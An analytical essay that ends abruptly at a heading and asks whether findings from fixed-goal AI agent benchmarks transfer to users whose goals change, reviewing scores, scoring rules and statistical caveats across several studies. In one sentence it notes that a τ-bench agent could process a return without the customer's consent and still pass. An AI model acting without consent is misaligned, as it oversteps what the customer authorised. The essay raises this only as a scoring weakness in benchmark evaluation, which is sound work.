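# Which conclusions from fixed-intent agent benchmarks hold for users whose goals change

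## What fixed-intent benchmarks measure and what they conclude

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to act on a person's behalf, for example by looking up records, running code or placing orders. Developers compare agents with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. In a growing number of benchmarks, the agent has to hold a conversation to find out what the task is. Recruiting people for thousands of these conversations is slow and expensive, so designers usually replace them with a simulated user, which is a second language model or a simpler rule-based program that plays the person.

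A simulated user needs a goal, so the designers write one in advance, give it to the simulated user, hide it from the agent, and check at the end whether the agent's result satisfies it. Such a test is a fixed-intent benchmark because the goal stays the same throughout the conversation, even if the agent learns it only gradually. The hidden goal is called the planted goal, and scoring an agent by whether its final result satisfies a specified goal is called outcome-match scoring.

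Real users move a date, drop a requirement, leave one errand for another, or find out what they want only after seeing a few options. Fixed-intent benchmarks have nonetheless produced general-sounding conclusions, such as that agents do better when they can ask questions, or that they lose track of a request that arrives in pieces. How far these conclusions apply to users whose goals change depends on how the tests work, and a single conversation shows most of how they do.

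### One conversation in τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests language models as customer-service agents for a fictional online shop and a fictional airline. The agent receives a policy document and tools that read from or write to the company's database, but it never sees the customer's instructions.

In one of the shop tasks, the simulated customer is Yusuf Rossi. His hidden instruction is to exchange two items from an order that has just arrived: a mechanical keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and a smart thermostat for one that works with Google Home instead of Apple HomeKit. If the shop has no clicky, full-size keyboard with RGB lighting, he is instructed to take one with no backlight.

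Rossi opens by asking about "a couple of exchanges". He declines to give the agent (GPT-4o) his email address but offers his name and postcode, which it uses to look up his account. When the agent asks what he wants to exchange, he describes only the keyboard. The agent retrieves the order and the shop's list of keyboards. The model he wants is out of stock, so the agent offers him one without a backlight at $269.16 and one with a white backlight at $244.91. Rossi chooses the one without a backlight and confirms. The agent calls the exchange tool for that single item, and the order's status changes to "exchange requested". Rossi then mentions the thermostat for the first time. The agent finds the one suitable model in stock, gets his confirmation and calls the exchange tool again, but the call returns an error because the order no longer counts as delivered. The agent transfers the case to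 a human, and the conversation ends.

Under the policy document, the agent could use the exchange tool only once per order and should have collected every item first. The answer key contains one exchange call covering both items. A program compares the final database with the one this call would have produced, finds one exchanged item instead of two, and gives a reward of 0.

The reward is the product of two terms, each either 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the information the task requires. In another task, for example, they must include "54.04" and "41.64", two sums the customer wants to know. The agent gets no credit for partly completing a task or for keeping the conversation pleasant.

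This check needs no human judgement, and it works only because the goal is fixed. Yao and colleagues wrote each instruction so that the shop's policy and the customer's preferences allowed exactly one final database. They drafted an instruction, ran a trial agent on it, looked for ambiguities in the conversation and rewrote the text until they found none. Even Rossi's apparent change of mind, when he settles for an unlit keyboard after asking for RGB, is scripted. If a real customer had looked at the same two keyboards and preferred the one with the white backlight, which was about $24 cheaper, an agent that gave him that one would have scored zero.

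This design is still in use. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) gave the simulated user its own tools, so the agent has to talk a customer through steps the agent cannot carry out itself, such as restarting a faulty phone. The best assistants solved 34–49% of the new tasks, according to the conference summary of *τ²-Bench*. The scoring rule, however, is much the same. *EAU* (2026), a paper on training agents, still counts a τ²-bench task as solved only when the final state matches the annotated target and the agent has passed on all the required information.

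### Learning a goal and changing a goal

Fixed-intent benchmarks contain only revealed goals, which stay the same while the agent learns more about them. For example, a man asking an agent to order his daughter's birthday cake knows from the start that he wants a chocolate cake for twelve people, without nuts, on Saturday. He begins with "I need a birthday cake for Saturday" and mentions the nuts three messages later.

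Now suppose he has asked for chocolate and then says that his daughter would prefer lemon. He has a revised goal, because he still wants a cake but has replaced one requirement. Adding a requirement, such as candles, or withdrawing one, such as the name in icing, would also revise the goal. If the agent still orders chocolate, it is following a stale requirement, which is one that the user has replaced or withdrawn.

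He might also put the cake aside and ask the agent to find a room for the party, which is a switched task. The party is still on Saturday for twelve guests, but the flavour of the cake no longer matters.

Or he might have had no idea what kind of cake he wanted. When the agent shows him three photographs, he realises that a tray of small tarts would suit the party better than any cake. This is a formed goal, meaning one the user did not have at the start but arrived at by seeing the options.

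*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), which also tests models on conversations with changing goals, formally defines part of this vocabulary. It describes the user's intent at each turn by a function *f* (what the user wants done), a set of details *C*, the subset of *C* that the user has disclosed so far, and a correct answer *y*. In a reveal, *f* and *C* stay constant and only the disclosed subset grows. In a revision, *f* and the number of disclosed details stay constant, but at least one value in *C* changes. In a switch, *f* changes, while the old and new sets of details overlap. This definition of a revision is narrower than the everyday idea, since it covers replacing a detail but not adding or dropping one. A formed goal hardly fits the notation, because every detail in *C* must already have a value for the user to disclose.

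When a goal is revealed, the agent only has to add to what it knows, but when a goal is revised, it has to overwrite something. A question in the first minute can get the man to mention the nuts, which he had in mind all along, but not the lemon if his daughter only announces her preference an hour later. Scoring a revealed goal takes one answer key, while scoring a revised goal also requires deciding which version of the goal counts.

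Readers can't always tell from a transcript whether a user's goal changed or the user hadn't fully stated it at first. A user who writes "No nuts, by the way" may have forgotten to mention an allergy or may have just learned of it. When the user is adding a requirement, this difference has little effect on the agent's next step, but it matters more for judging whether the agent should have asked earlier.

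*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes goals as "vague, evolving, or indirectly expressed", which is confusing because it draws each simulated user's preferences before the conversation starts and never alters them. Only the agent's knowledge of those preferences changes during the test.

### Four conclusions from fixed goals

The first conclusion is that agents do better on incomplete tasks when they can ask questions. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LHAW*, using complete tasks from three existing benchmarks that cover tool use, office work in a simulated company, and software repair. They had a language model identify important information in each task, such as a threshold or a file location, and deleted one or two pieces. They then ran agents on the incomplete tasks to see how much the deletions reduced performance, and kept 285 of these tasks. Finally, they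 gave the agents a tool for asking questions of a simulated user, who answers only about the deleted information and tells the agent to use its best judgement on everything else.

On the tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 100% to 47% when information was missing and recovered to 78% once it could ask. (A task counts as solved here if at least one of three attempts succeeds.) Pu and colleagues kept only tool-use tasks that Opus 4.5 and two other models had already solved, which explains the 100%, so the meaningful comparison is between 47% and 78%. On office work, the option to ask raised scores by only about 4 to 7 points. On software repair, it moved GPT-5.2 from 69% to 91%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stayed at 79%. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its attempts and Sonnet 4.5 in 11%.

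GPT-5.2 asked the most questions on all three benchmarks, but on the tool-use and office tasks its performance improved the least, or close to the least, per question. The simulated user always had the missing fact, and the fact stayed true, so *LHAW* measures the value of asking only under those conditions.

*UserBench* tests how much agents find out about what a user wants when planning travel. Each simulated user has preferences about flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars or restaurants, but never states them outright. Someone who wants a direct flight, for example, talks about a tightly packed schedule. The user reveals a preference this way when the agent asks about the right topic, or volunteers one after several turns without progress. Qian and colleagues tested eleven models on more than 400 scenarios. In the main setting, where the agent may recommend only one option for each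 part of the trip, Claude 4 Sonnet drew out the most preferences by asking, at 26%. On average, the models' answers fitted everything the user wanted only about 20% of the time.

Agents that uncovered more of a user's preferences did not always score higher. GPT-4o had the highest overall score in the main setting, 0.329 on a scale from 0 to 1, although Claude 4 Sonnet uncovered more preferences. When agents could recommend several options and the benchmark counted the best one, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.710, while the share of preferences revealed in its conversations fell from 27% to 15%. Qian and colleagues attribute such gains largely to guessing and broad coverage. Even when the user's goal is fixed, a good result is therefore weak evidence that the agent understood the user.

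The best-known conclusion is that models perform worse when a user reveals an instruction gradually. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces that together carry the same information. The instructions cover six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and school mathematics. For example, a word problem about snowballs becomes an opening question ("How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?") followed by separate remarks about how many he makes in an hour, how many he needs and how fast they melt. A simulated user reveals at most one piece per turn. Performance fell from about 90% with the whole instruction given at once to about 65% with the pieces spread over a conversation. Averaged over 15 models and the six tasks, the relative loss was 39%.

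When the models received all the pieces together in a single list, they kept 95% of their original performance, so cutting up the instructions did little damage by itself. The loss came mostly from inconsistency. The models' best runs got only about 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled. According to Laban and Hayashi, the models tend to give a complete answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and keep those assumptions when the real information arrives.

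*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in simulated sales and customer-service work. Leading agents solved about 58% of tasks from a single request, but about 35% when the simulated user gave the details gradually. The cause of the drop is more disputed than the drop itself. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than a lack of ability to do the tasks. Either way, the finding is about goals that are revealed gradually, because each remark in the snowball conversation adds a fact without retracting an earlier one.

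All of these figures depend on a further conclusion, that automatic scoring of such conversations is reliable. The most direct support comes from Laban and Hayashi, who checked several hundred simulated conversations by hand. They found errors by the simulated user, or by the small models that classify replies and extract answers, in fewer than 5% of the conversations. The error counted against the model under test in fewer than 2%. Their check tested how reliably the simulation reveals a fixed instruction and marks the answer. It is much weaker evidence about judges, meaning language models or people who rate a conversation or result that no program can check, because only one of the six tasks (summarising documents) relied on one.

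Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed shop conversations in τ-bench and traced four of the failures to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instruction. Because they inspected only failures, they could not catch undeserved passes, which they acknowledge are possible. For example, an agent that processes a return without the customer's consent breaks the shop's policy but can still leave the database in the correct state. In *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o both to extract final answers and to judge whether agents had properly refused to disclose confidential information. Tack and colleagues call the reliability of language-model judges an open question.

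### What "carrying over" can mean

Whether these conclusions transfer to users with changing goals involves several questions, and their answers can differ. The first is whether scores carry over, so that an agent that solves 70% of fixed-goal tasks also solves about 70% when goals change. The others are whether agents keep the same ranking, whether a technique has the same effect, and whether the score still measures the same thing.

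A benchmark's ranking of agents can easily hold for users whose goals change even when its scores do not. The invented figures below show three agents on a fixed-intent benchmark and in two hypothetical settings where users change their goals.

| | Fixed goals | Changing goals, world 1 | Changing goals, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 72% | 52% | 69% |
| Agent B | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Agent C | 68% | 48% | 71% |

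In world 1 every agent loses 20 points. Anyone who relied on the old scores to predict how many customers would leave satisfied would be badly wrong, but a company that had chosen agent A would still have the best of the three. In world 2 the average remains at 70% and no agent moves by more than three points, so the scores hold up well, yet the order has turned upside down and the company has bought the worst one. (With only 100 tasks per agent, gaps of two points would be within the noise, and the original ranking would have meant little in the first place. A real comparison needs wider gaps or far more tasks.)

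Whether a technique's effect holds can be independent of both. Suppose a tool for asking questions raises an agent's score from 50% to 70% when goals are fixed. If it raises the score from 30% to 50% when goals change, the benefit is still 20 points, although both scores are lower. If it instead raises the score from 50% to 52%, the starting score is unchanged but the benefit is only 2 points.

Some techniques that help when goals are fixed will probably be less reliable when goals change. To reduce the losses they had found, Laban and Hayashi had the user's side repeat everything disclosed so far at each turn. On four of the tasks, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59% to 65% and GPT-4o mini's from 50% to 62%. Repetition is harmless when every earlier statement is still true. But if a customer switched from chocolate to lemon, the same procedure would repeat the request for chocolate at every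 later turn unless something first removed it.

Validity is the hardest of these to judge from a table of results, because the scoring program produces numbers whether or not they are valid. Suppose 100 customers each start with a planted goal and 20 of them change their minds along the way. One agent ignores every change but otherwise makes no mistakes. It scores 100% against the planted goals, although only 80 customers got what they wanted in the end. A second agent follows every change correctly and satisfies all 100 customers, but scores 80%. The program makes no error in either case. It measures whether the agent met each customer's original goal, which is the same as serving the customer only if that goal doesn't change.

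Updating the answer key would fix that example, at least where the customers say clearly what they now want. Formed goals are a harder problem for measures like the one in *UserBench*, the percentage of the user's preferences that the agent uncovers. Calculating that percentage requires a complete list of preferences. For the man who had not yet thought of tarts, no such list exists when the conversation begins, so a low score could mean that the agent asked badly or that there was nothing to find yet.

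## The same task stated at once or through a changing conversation

If an agent scores lower on a test with changing goals than on a fixed-intent benchmark, the changing goals may not be the cause, because the two tests usually also differ in their tasks and scoring rules. A cleaner comparison gives the agent the same task twice, once in a single message and once through a conversation in which the goal changes, and scores both attempts with the same answer key. Tack and colleagues ran this comparison in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, using tasks from four existing benchmarks.

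### Building the conversation backwards

When a user's goal changes, a benchmark normally needs a new answer key. Tack and colleagues avoided writing one by putting the original task at the end of the conversation and inventing the earlier turns.

One example comes from BrowseComp+, a set of research questions that an agent answers by searching a curated collection of documents. The question asks for the name of an ancient village and gives three details. The village belongs to a National Historic Landmark dating to A.D. 1350, the landmark has a trail 1,100 to 1,500 feet long, and it lies 34 to 36 miles from Santa Fe's airport. GPT-5.1 split this question into a goal (name the village) and the three details, then wrote material for the earlier turns. For a revision, it changed 1350 to 1400, so that the user could give the wrong date first and correct it later. For a switch, it wrote a different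 question that the user might have asked beforehand, such as how long the landmark's trail is. Reveals needed no new material, because the user can hold some details back until later.

A scheduling program ordered these events so that the user always gives a wrong value before correcting it, fully specifies one task before switching to the next, and has disclosed every detail of the original question by the last turn. The benchmark's own checker can therefore grade the agent's last answer. GPT-5.1 also screened the material and rejected an item if, for example, the details invented for an earlier task changed the answer to the final one.

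In most of the experiments, the user's messages came from templates that put a stock phrase such as "Wait, I need to correct that" before the new information. The results therefore cover changes the user announces, not silent ones. The checker grades only the last turn, so it doesn't penalize an agent for wrong work in earlier turns.

Working backwards also means that every revision ends at the published version of the problem. A model that memorised a well-known maths question in training would already have the right number when the user corrects the wrong one. Revisions could therefore look easier in this test than revisions that end at an unpublished version.

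### Nine models on four kinds of task

Tack and colleagues used 200 school maths problems from GSM8K, 100 BIRD-SQL questions that the agent must turn into database queries, 100 BrowseComp+ questions and 50 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. Each conversation in the main test had two reveals, two revisions and two switches, spread over up to seven user turns. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved from a single message and the percentage solved through the changing conversation.

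| Model | Maths | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98 → 82 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 → 83 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 → 82 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
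| Kimi K2.5 | 97 → 75.5 | 72 → 66 | 44 → 30 | 82 → 70 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

Tack and colleagues conclude that strong performance on single-message tasks does not transfer to changing conversations, and this is right for the scores themselves. On maths, database queries and search, all nine models did worse in the changing conversation. The average fell from 97% to 79% on maths, from 74% to 64% on database queries and from 47% to 35% on search.

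The three zeros for software repair mostly mean that the agents ran out of tool calls, and they are poor evidence that the agents misunderstood what the user wanted. Agents could make at most 100 calls per turn, and Tack and colleagues report that several, including GPT-5.1, reached this limit. Nearly all the calls were for looking through files, and fewer than 4 in 100 were for running or editing anything. Tack and colleagues raised the limit to 200 for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 because these models hit it more readily, so DeepSeek's unchanged 76% comes from a run with twice GPT-5.1's limit.

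In *SpecPath*, a test of coding agents, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such limits can matter. They repeated 41 runs that had timed out, this time with double the time. Of the 32 repeats they could score, 26 succeeded.

### Reveals, revisions and switches taken separately

A third of the events in the main test are reveals, which fixed-intent benchmarks already contain. To see what a change of goal adds, the comparison has to be between revealing a fixed goal and changing it. Tack and colleagues ran the event types separately for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, with two events per conversation. These are the results for GPT-5.5, in percent:

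| Conversation | Maths | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | 99 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Two reveals | 96 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Two revisions | 97 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Two switches | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| Two revisions, two switches | 84.5 | 68 | 54 | 80 |
| Two of each | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

GPT-5.5 scored at least as high when the user revised the goal as when the user revealed it gradually, on all four datasets. The same was true of GPT-5.1 on three datasets, but on maths it solved one fewer task out of 200 when the goal was revised (96.5% against 97%).

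Most of these gaps are too small to show that revisions are easier. The maths sample is large enough that an extra loss of more than about three points is unlikely. On the other datasets, noise could still mask a loss of several points. But if announced revisions did the kind of damage that the paper's title suggests, at least one of the eight comparisons should have shown some sign of it, and none did.

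Switching tasks lowered GPT-5.5's score from 99% to 87.5% on maths and from 80% to 65% on database queries, in both cases far below its score with gradual reveals. GPT-5.1 lost about as much. On search, however, GPT-5.5 scored lowest (46%) when the goal was revealed gradually but never changed. It scored 57% with changing goals, so testing it only with gradual reveals would have underestimated how well it handled them.

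The paper also says that performance generally falls as more kinds of event are combined. This holds for maths, but the trend reverses on database queries, where both models did better with all three kinds of event than with switches alone.

Part of the difficulty of switching can be seen in the messages. In one database conversation the user writes, "Hold on, instead of listing them, I want the count." The agent has to work out from earlier turns that "them" means female customers, born before 1950, in the district of Sokolov, while ignoring any conditions that applied only to the previous task. Tack and colleagues found that models did better when a maths conversation ended straight after a switch than when further reveals or revisions followed. People might sometimes hesitate over the same messages too, and a human baseline would show how many of the lost points come from the wording.

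Longer conversations do not explain the drop. GPT-5.1 solved 87% of maths problems in a four-turn conversation with one event of each kind, and 87.5% when the user repeated earlier turns to extend it to seven. When three more events replaced the repeats, the score fell to 82%. However, repeating a detail may help the model, and the extra events included a switch, which could account for the whole difference.

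### Revisions in other experiments

Revisions also did little harm to performance in tests of much smaller models. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on maths problems. The user either supplied the details one at a time or gave the complete problem with wrong values and then corrected them. All four models did better with the corrections. For instance, Qwen2.5-3B scored 60% with corrections and 49% with details given one at a time, while Qwen3-4B scored 81% and 77%.

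A likely reason is that a complete problem with a wrong number in it still shows the model what kind of calculation the user needs, whereas a fragment encourages it to guess. A first reply with the right method and one wrong number is easier to correct than one based on a guess about the whole problem. When Chen, Zhang and their co-authors had GPT-4o classify the causes of wrong final answers, it attributed 70–90% of them to the model's own earlier replies.

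In these comparisons, the user revises the task instead of revealing it gradually. In an ordinary conversation, a user does both, explaining a task bit by bit and then changing part of it. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this combination on newer models with a benchmark called Intent-Eval. It has 414 tasks covering maths, code, database queries and tool calls, each in several versions. In the basic version, the user reveals the task piece by piece. In the others, the user also spends two extra messages on one detail, asking neutral questions about it, proposing a new value and confirming it, or proposing a new value and then dropping the idea.

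| Version of the task | Average accuracy, eight models |
|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 91.7% |
| Gradual reveal | 55.4% |
| Gradual reveal, neutral questions | 51.0% |
| Gradual reveal, change proposed and confirmed | 49.9% |
| Gradual reveal, change proposed and dropped | 47.4% |

Adding a confirmed change to the gradual reveal lowered scores by about 5.5 points. Adding two neutral questions about the same detail instead lowered them by 4.4, which leaves only about one point for the change itself. The largest of the three losses came when the user proposed a change and then dropped it, leaving the goal as it was. On these figures, interrupting a task does more harm than changing its goal.

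Intent-Eval also addresses the concern that models may have memorised the problems, because its confirmed changes turn the published version into a task with a newly computed answer. When Chen and colleagues stated the altered tasks directly in one message, the models solved 90.9% of them, almost the same rate as on the originals. Remembering the published answers therefore seems to help little on these tasks.

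The 36-point loss from gradual reveal calls for more caution, because it is far larger than anything Tack and colleagues found for reveals and the benchmark's design may explain part of it. Five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% on the database tasks in the gradual version, although they differ greatly in strength and each had solved more than 92% of the tasks from a single message. Such uniform scores suggest that something in the set-up limits how well any model can do on the gradual version.

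The effect of a confirmed change, beyond that of gradual reveal, varied widely among the newer models tested. Over all 414 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 61% with gradual reveal and 62% when the user also changed a detail. GPT-5.6-Luna went from 63% to 60%, which is within the noise, and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 56% to 50%. A model listed as 3.7-Flash fell much further, from 62% to 46%, mainly because it solved 99 of the 100 code tasks with gradual reveal but only 44 after a change. GPT-5.6-Luna's small average loss also included a larger drop on the maths tasks, from 77% to 64%. Intent-Eval doesn't include task switches, which did the most damage in the earlier experiment, so there is still no test of this kind for them on newer models.

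### Knowing the goal and acting on it

An agent that gives the wrong answer after the user's goal changes may have lost track of the goal, or it may have identified the goal and still failed to meet it. To check for the first problem, Tack and colleagues stopped GPT-5.1 after every turn of a maths conversation and asked it to state the user's current goal. A separate judge compared each statement with the true goal.

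| Event | Goal stated correctly, one event | Goal stated correctly, two events |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal | 99% | 98% |
| Revision | 98% | 96% |
| Switch | 89% | 82% |

Accuracy at inferring a goal thus stays almost as high after announced revisions, at least for this model on simple problems, but it drops after switches. The model's final answers were 97% correct after two reveals, 96.5% after two revisions and 87% after two switches. On maths, there is little sign that the model identifies the goal but fails to act on it. The problems are so easy that GPT-5.1 gets nearly all of them right once it has understood the question.

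To test the second possibility, Tack and colleagues tracked the goal for the model. In database conversations with GPT-5.5, they added a correct summary to every user message after the first, giving the current goal and every condition disclosed so far, with any revised values updated. After task switches, this raised the score from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% that GPT-5.5 reached from a single message. A simpler reminder to list the relevant conditions before answering also helped, but by less.

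Two-thirds of the loss from switching therefore disappeared once the model no longer had to work out the goal. This fits a result from Liu and colleagues, who recovered much of the accuracy lost in gradual conversations by rewriting the user's input. The remaining five points would be the loss from acting on a known goal in a cluttered conversation, but they amount to five tasks in a sample of 100, so the evidence for this second loss is thin. Scores with the summary stayed below the single-message score of 80% in every type of conversation, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because all those comparisons use that same score.

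The two tests also used different models and tasks, GPT-5.1 on maths and GPT-5.5 on database queries. Running both tests on the same conversations would show directly how often an agent states the goal correctly and then answers a different question.

The second problem is still worth taking seriously, because a summary of the goal leaves the model's own earlier replies in the conversation, and those can mislead it. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes gradually revealed maths problems in which a detail the model made up in an early reply carried through several turns and led to a wrong final answer.

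Intent-Eval includes versions in which the user states the task, proposes a change and confirms it, all within one message, so the model has no earlier replies to mislead it. This wording lowered scores by 5.7 points on average compared with stating the altered task directly, but the loss fell mostly on weaker models. Qwen3-8B dropped from 87% to 69%, while GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 lost nothing. The stronger models can evidently understand a correction, so any trouble they have with one in a longer exchange must come from the surrounding conversation.

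Following the old requirement accounts for only part of that trouble. Chen and colleagues examined tasks that a model solved in the basic conversation but failed once the user had changed a detail. The old value appeared in only 31% of the wrong answers. In one such case, Claude Sonnet 5 was calculating what remained of a $2,400 paycheck after retirement savings and a car payment. The user raised the car payment from 20% to 21%, but the model still used 20%.

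More thinking time did not make up for the changing goals. GPT-5.1 scored 82% on the changing maths conversations with its reasoning mode on and 83% with it off. Training did help. Tack and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, for fewer than 50 steps on maths conversations with changing goals, and its score on such conversations rose from 64% to 76%, with no loss on single-message problems. Part of the gap between single-message problems and changing conversations may exist because such conversations are rare in training.

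### Whether the ranking of models carries over

In the database column of the main table, the single-message ranking does not seem to hold in changing conversations. When the task was stated in a single message, GPT-5.5 came first, GPT-5.2 second and DeepSeek V3.2 third. In the changing conversations, GPT-5.2 dropped to seventh and DeepSeek to last, behind Mistral Large 3, which had trailed every other model by at least 11 points in the single-message results.

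With 100 tasks, a score of around 75% has a margin of error of roughly 8 points. Eight of the nine models started between 72% and 80%, so their original order was mostly due to chance. GPT-5.2's fall to seventh place is weak evidence for the same reason. It finished 5 to 7 points behind the four models just above it, a gap that could easily disappear on another hundred tasks.

DeepSeek's result is more solid. Its score fell 23 points on the same 100 questions, which is too much to put down to chance, even allowing for its being the most extreme of nine models. The sample supports the claim that a model can rank near the top on complete database questions and fall well behind when the conversation changes, but it doesn't support an exact order for the other models. It also doesn't show that changes of goal caused DeepSeek's fall, because Tack and colleagues separated reveals from revisions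 and switches only for the two GPT models.

On search, where single-message scores ranged from 17% to 65%, the ranking barely changed when the goal changed during the conversation. Only GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.20 traded places, and they were one point apart both before and after. On maths, by contrast, all nine models' single-message scores were within 3.5 points of one another, too close to rank with much confidence. GPT-5.4 and its two smaller versions, for example, scored nearly the same on complete maths problems, but the smallest, GPT-5.4 nano, fell much further when the goal changed. At least in these data, whether a ranking transfers seems to depend on whether the original benchmark clearly separated the models.

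Wu and colleagues gave 14 combinations of model and agent software the same final requirements for five programming tasks, but with different histories. One history stated the requirements directly. Others spread them over several messages, replaced an old rule, withdrew a temporary one or repeated the request. The agent received the whole history before it started work. Average success was 78.8% for the direct version, 77.7% for the spread-out one, 81.1% after a replacement and 80.3% after a withdrawal. Replacing or withdrawing a rule therefore did not lower average success, though similar averages can hide considerable variation.

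Wu and colleagues then compared individual runs. Of 100 that succeeded with the direct version, 35 had a counterpart that failed with at least one of the four other histories. They take this as a sign that the way requirements are presented affects whether the agent meets them, but a good part of the difference could be chance, because agents do not produce the same program every time. If each rerun had a 10% chance of failing regardless of the history, about 34 of the 100 would fail at least once in four reruns. The history that only repeated requirements, without changing them, produced the most failures (19), and the one that replaced an old rule produced the fewest (8). Running the direct version four more times for each success would show how many failures to expect from chance alone.

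## Requirements that are replaced or withdrawn

When Tack and colleagues had the user announce two revisions in a short conversation, GPT-5.5 lost at most four points on any of their four kinds of task. Longer work can involve many more changes, some of which withdraw a requirement without replacing it. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested such conversations with the IntentFlux benchmark in *When Users Change Their Minds* and found far larger losses.

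### Three kinds of edit

IntentFlux represents the user's goal as a set of short requirements in plain language, which can be changed by Add, Delete and Replace edits. If *G* is the current set, replacing *g* with *g′* gives (*G* \ {*g*}) ∪ {*g′*}. After all the edits have been applied in order, the original task's grader scores the agent's last answer against the final set.

The benchmark includes two kinds of requirement that later stop applying. A variant is a plausible alternative value, such as a different programming language, that the user replaces. A decoy is a plausible constraint that the user withdraws. Zhang and colleagues kept a decoy only if obeying it would change the grade.

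An invented task shows how this works. A teacher wants a function that averages exam marks.

| The teacher writes | Edit | Requirements now in force |
|---|---|---|
| "Average the marks, round to a whole number and drop the lowest mark." | (start) | average; whole number; drop the lowest |
| "Make that one decimal place." | Replace | average; one decimal; drop the lowest |
| "Leave out anyone who was absent." | Add | average; one decimal; drop the lowest; leave out absentees |
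| "Actually, keep the lowest mark in." | Delete | average; one decimal; leave out absentees |

The teacher then asks for the finished function without repeating any of this. For marks of 51, 70 and 75 and one absent student, the correct result is 65.3. A function that still rounds to a whole number returns 65, and one that still drops the lowest mark returns 72.5. Dropping the lowest mark therefore qualifies as a decoy. The benchmark would not use a withdrawn request to sort the marks first, because sorting does not change the average.

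Zhang and colleagues built such conversations from existing tasks in programming, school maths, querying databases, describing tables, summarising and calling tools. The easy, medium and hard conditions allow up to one, three or five variants per requirement, and the same number of decoys. Conversations average 13 turns in the easy condition and 37 in the hard one. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash plays the user and announces each change, whereas *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) also tests unannounced changes. In an audit of 100 simulated user messages, 96% expressed the intended edit faithfully, so garbled instructions are unlikely to explain a large loss.

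### Eight models on 125 tasks

In the main test, eight models each attempted the same 125 tasks four times, once with the final requirements stated directly and once in each of the three conditions. The table gives the percentage of tasks that earned full credit.

| Model | Stated directly | Easy | Medium | Hard | Loss from direct to hard, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64.0 | 44.8 | 31.2 | 19.2 | 44.8 (36.0 to 53.6) |
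| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63.2 | 38.4 | 32.0 | 26.4 | 36.8 (28.0 to 45.6) |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8 | 37.6 | 26.4 | 22.4 | 38.4 (30.4 to 47.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2 | 34.4 | 24.0 | 18.4 | 40.8 (30.4 to 51.2) |
| HY3 | 59.2 | 32.8 | 30.4 | 20.0 | 39.2 (30.4 to 48.0) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 59.2 | 28.8 | 24.0 | 23.2 | 36.0 (28.0 to 44.8) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.4 | 36.8 | 37.6 | 20.0 | 38.4 (29.6 to 47.2) |
| GLM 5.2 | 57.6 | 36.8 | 30.4 | 23.2 | 34.4 (26.4 to 43.2) |

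Every model lost more than half of its score, and none of the intervals comes anywhere near zero.

The direct scores look low for models this strong because 42 of the 125 tasks ask for table descriptions or summaries, and full credit on those is almost unattainable. Gemini 3.5 Flash didn't earn full credit on any of them, even with the requirements stated directly. If the other models didn't either, the highest possible score is 83 of 125 tasks, or 66.4%. On those 83 tasks, the models went from solving 87–96% to 28–40%.

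The models are so close to this ceiling that their direct scores are weak evidence of which is best. Only eight tasks separate first from last in the direct condition, and only ten in the hard one, so even large changes in rank between the two reflect small differences in score. Qwen3.6 Plus falls from first place to seventh in the hard condition, and GLM 5.2 climbs from last to joint second. The intervals for the losses also all overlap. A different model leads in each of the three conditions with changes, which could easily happen if the models were about equally good.

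The number of changes mattered more for some kinds of task than for others. In a larger run with 627 tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash's score on one set of programming problems fell from 0.58 in the easy condition to 0.27 in the hard one. Its score on tool calls rose from 0.66 to 0.71, a difference of five tasks out of 105. Changing the requirements still hurt its performance on tool calls. On the 21 tool-calling tasks in the main test, Gemini solved six fewer in the easy condition than when the requirements were stated directly, and seven fewer in the hard one, so the additional changes made little further difference.

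### What the length control rules out

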